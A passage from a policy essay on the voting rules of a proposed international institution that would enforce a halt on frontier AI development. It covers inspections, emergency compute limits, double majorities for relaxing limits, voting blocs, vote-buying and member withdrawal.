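A reverse rule fails if it depends on another decision that one state can block. In MIRI's draft, either leading state could refuse to appoint a new Director-General when the previous one's term ended. If the Director-General were responsible for ordering inspections, a vacancy would stop them without anyone voting against an inspection. A halt treaty should keep officials in office until members choose their successors, let a deputy act if the post falls vacant, and let inspections go ahead while an appeal is pending.

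### A mixed design

A halt institution could combine the best rule for each decision. In the 100-state example, it might have a council of 20, with seats for A, B, four middle powers and 14 of the 90 others. If the 90 rotated through their 14 seats in two-year terms, each would serve about once every 13 years.

Any member, or the Director-General, could order an inspection. It would go ahead unless 15 of the 20 council members voted within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused could vote. If the Director-General ordered an inspection in A, A would need the votes of 15 of the other 19 members to stop it. Even if B voted to stop it, A would need 14 of the remaining 18.

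The Director-General could also lower the training ceiling in an emergency, for 90 days and then for 90 more, unless 14 council members cancelled the change. During those six months, all 100 states would decide whether to make the lower ceiling permanent. That would take 51 votes, including at least one leader's, so neither leader could block it alone.

Six months should usually be long enough for an emergency limit. If the computing needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, as in the estimate Scher and colleagues cite, halving the ceiling would offset seven to eight months of progress. A limit that stayed until members cancelled it would protect the halt better, but few governments would let one unelected official change the law indefinitely.

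To relax limits, the members would need a double majority of both leaders and two-thirds (66) of the other 98 states. Either leader could block the change, and so could any 33 of the other states. Requiring the other states' votes would prevent the bargain they fear most, in which A and B exempt each other's companies. For a narrow medical exemption, the council could decide instead, with the agreement of both leaders and 12 of its other 18 members.

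A committee of seven payers and seven recipients would decide on benefits and the budget under the ozone fund's rule. The World Bank's investment insurer, MIGA, also gives developed and developing countries equal votes overall, as Forethought notes, so lenders have accepted parity before. The treaty would fix the leaders' contributions, and the previous year's budget and benefits would continue until the committee agreed on new ones.

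| Decision | Smallest group that can make it happen | Smallest group that can stop it | If members cannot agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | One state or the Director-General | 15 of 20 council members | Inspectors go in |
| Set an emergency limit | The Director-General | 14 of 20 council members | The limit holds for up to 180 days |
| Tighten limits permanently | 51 states, including a leader | Both leaders | The old limit returns |
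| Relax limits | Both leaders and 66 others | One leader, or 33 others | The limit stays |
| Set budget and benefits | 10 of 14 committee members | 4 from one side | Last year's amounts continue |

The first rule would disadvantage small states. A leading state could order repeated inspections of Kenya's few data centres, and Kenya would struggle to find 15 votes to stop them. The drafts' limit of 20 inspections a year in each country would hardly help if Kenya had only two sites. A limit for each site would be fairer, and an accuser that abused its right should have to pay for the inspection and the disruption.

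### Blocs

The numbers above apply when states vote independently, but states often vote in blocs. Suppose 20 of the 100 states always vote together and the other 80 toss coins. In an ordinary majority vote, a measure that the bloc supports passes about 98% of the time, compared with 46% if all 100 toss coins. If the bloc opposes the measure, it passes about 1% of the time. A leader with 20 loyal allies could therefore usually prevent a permanent tightening without a veto.

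The double majority for relaxing limits is much safer. If both leaders and a bloc of 20 wanted to relax them, they would still need 46 of the other 78 votes, and they would get that many only 7% of the time if those 78 voted at random. A bloc opposed to relaxing the limits could easily prevent it, but the halt would stay in place. On inspections, a bloc would need three-quarters of the council.

A treaty could try to weaken blocs by counting only the votes of members that attend and vote for themselves. The European Union would resist this. KEI's *Voting rights in treaties* (2024) describes a treaty that lets the EU cast its members' votes even when those members are absent. In the talks on a pandemic agreement, EU negotiators threatened to walk out over a text that would have limited votes to parties present.

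Banning blocs would also hurt the states that most need them. In the 1960s and 1970s developing countries pushed for formal bloc voting, and UNCTAD, founded in 1964, was the first organisation to adopt it for political groups, according to Forethought. A poor state with two diplomats and no AI specialists may vote more wisely if it shares technical staff with its neighbours. The 33 states that can block a relaxation will rarely do so unless they organise. The best answer is to accept blocs but avoid deciding by simple majority where a leader's bloc could do serious harm. For permanent tightening, this might mean giving each region a fixed share of the votes needed to block, so that no leader could stop a tighter limit with allies from one region.

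### Bought votes

A leading state might also buy votes with loans, weapons or cheap access to AI. The reverse rule makes it harder to block an inspection this way. Suppose A faces an inspection, and 12 of the other 19 council members want it to go ahead and seven want to stop it. If the inspection needed 11 yes votes, A could defeat it by buying two of the 12. Under the reverse rule, A must buy eight of them within 12 hours.

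A patient buyer would start years earlier, however. Temporary members of the Security Council tend to receive larger IMF loans, and a leading state could similarly cultivate states before they joined the halt institution's council. A secret ballot would help because the buyer could not check how a government voted, but that government's citizens could not check either. This seems acceptable for votes on inspections, since a small state's main fear is retaliation, but votes to relax limits should be public.

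Those votes are also the ones most worth buying. If only one leader wanted looser limits, buying the votes of all 98 non-leading states would not be enough, because the other leader could still refuse. If both leaders wanted looser limits and 40 non-leading states already agreed, the leaders would have to buy 26 more votes. At an invented price of $200 million each, this would cost $5.2 billion, which two governments with large AI industries could easily afford.

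The strongest defence is to require the same double majority twice, a year apart. The leaders would have to keep 66 governments loyal through a year of elections and public argument, and some of those governments might ask for more money the second time. The delay would also hold up safe and useful relaxations, but the council could grant exemptions in the meantime. The treaty should also distribute benefits by a formula, so that a leader could not cut off a state that voted against it. No voting rule can prevent a leader from offering loans or weapons from outside the institution.

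Four bought recipients could also block the budget. Because last year's amounts would continue, they could freeze the institution's growth but not starve it.

### A leader that refuses inspectors

The United States and China have both joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which one state can demand an inspection on their territory and stopping it takes 31 council votes. So for chemical plants they have accepted, at least formally, the principle that a few smaller states can prevent others from blocking an inspection. They might still never agree to such inspections for AI.

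A sceptic would answer that states accepted challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention because they did not expect anyone to request one. The American law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Frontier data centres are also more valuable than most chemical plants, and inspectors could learn more from them.

The better argument is that each leader wants to inspect the other. Under the reverse rule, each gives up the veto it would have in MIRI's draft and gains access to inspect its rival. A leader that meant to keep the agreement would probably benefit, since the worst outcome for it is to stop while its rival secretly continues.

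Limits on what inspectors may see would make this easier to accept. Scher and colleagues expect that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, so the draft allows less intrusive methods at sensitive sites. They concede that different methods could look unfair. Non-leading states should therefore insist that the technical staff, not the owner, decide whether a method is good enough.

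If a leader signed but then turned inspectors away, the refusal could count as a violation under the treaty without another vote. Automatically stopping the leader's supplies of chips and chipmaking machines would hurt it far more than suspending its votes. The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 and restored them only in July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). By then the Assad government had fallen. The suspension had not brought that government into compliance, and a leading state would probably care even less about losing its votes.

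Some leaders might still accept only each other's inspectors. Non-leading states could then ask for observers on every visit and a copy of every final report, which all members receive under the Chemical Weapons Convention. They would lose the power to order an inspection of a leader but would know whether the leaders were inspecting each other.

### Members that leave

No voting rule can keep a leading state in the institution if that state has decided to leave and can survive the loss of chips and trade. Voting rules matter more for the other 98 states, because some may leave after losing a vote, and their departure can change the result of the next vote.

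Suppose 65 non-leading states want to relax limits and 33 object. The proposal needs a two-thirds majority, or 66 votes, so it fails by one. If the 33 then left in protest over something else, the threshold would fall to 44 and the relaxation would pass easily. Opponents of looser limits would help the other side by leaving, and leading states that wanted looser limits would have a reason to drive them out.

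Suspensions create a similar problem. If the institution suspended 20 opponents for minor violations and stopped counting them, the number of votes needed would fall from 66 to 52. The treaty should therefore keep requiring 66 votes after a suspension, and for perhaps five years after a withdrawal, so that an absent state counts as a vote against relaxing the limits. If more than 32 states left, nobody could relax the limits until the five years ended, even if researchers had learned how to build the technology safely. This delay would be harmful, but less dangerous than letting the leaders relax the halt by reducing the institution's membership.
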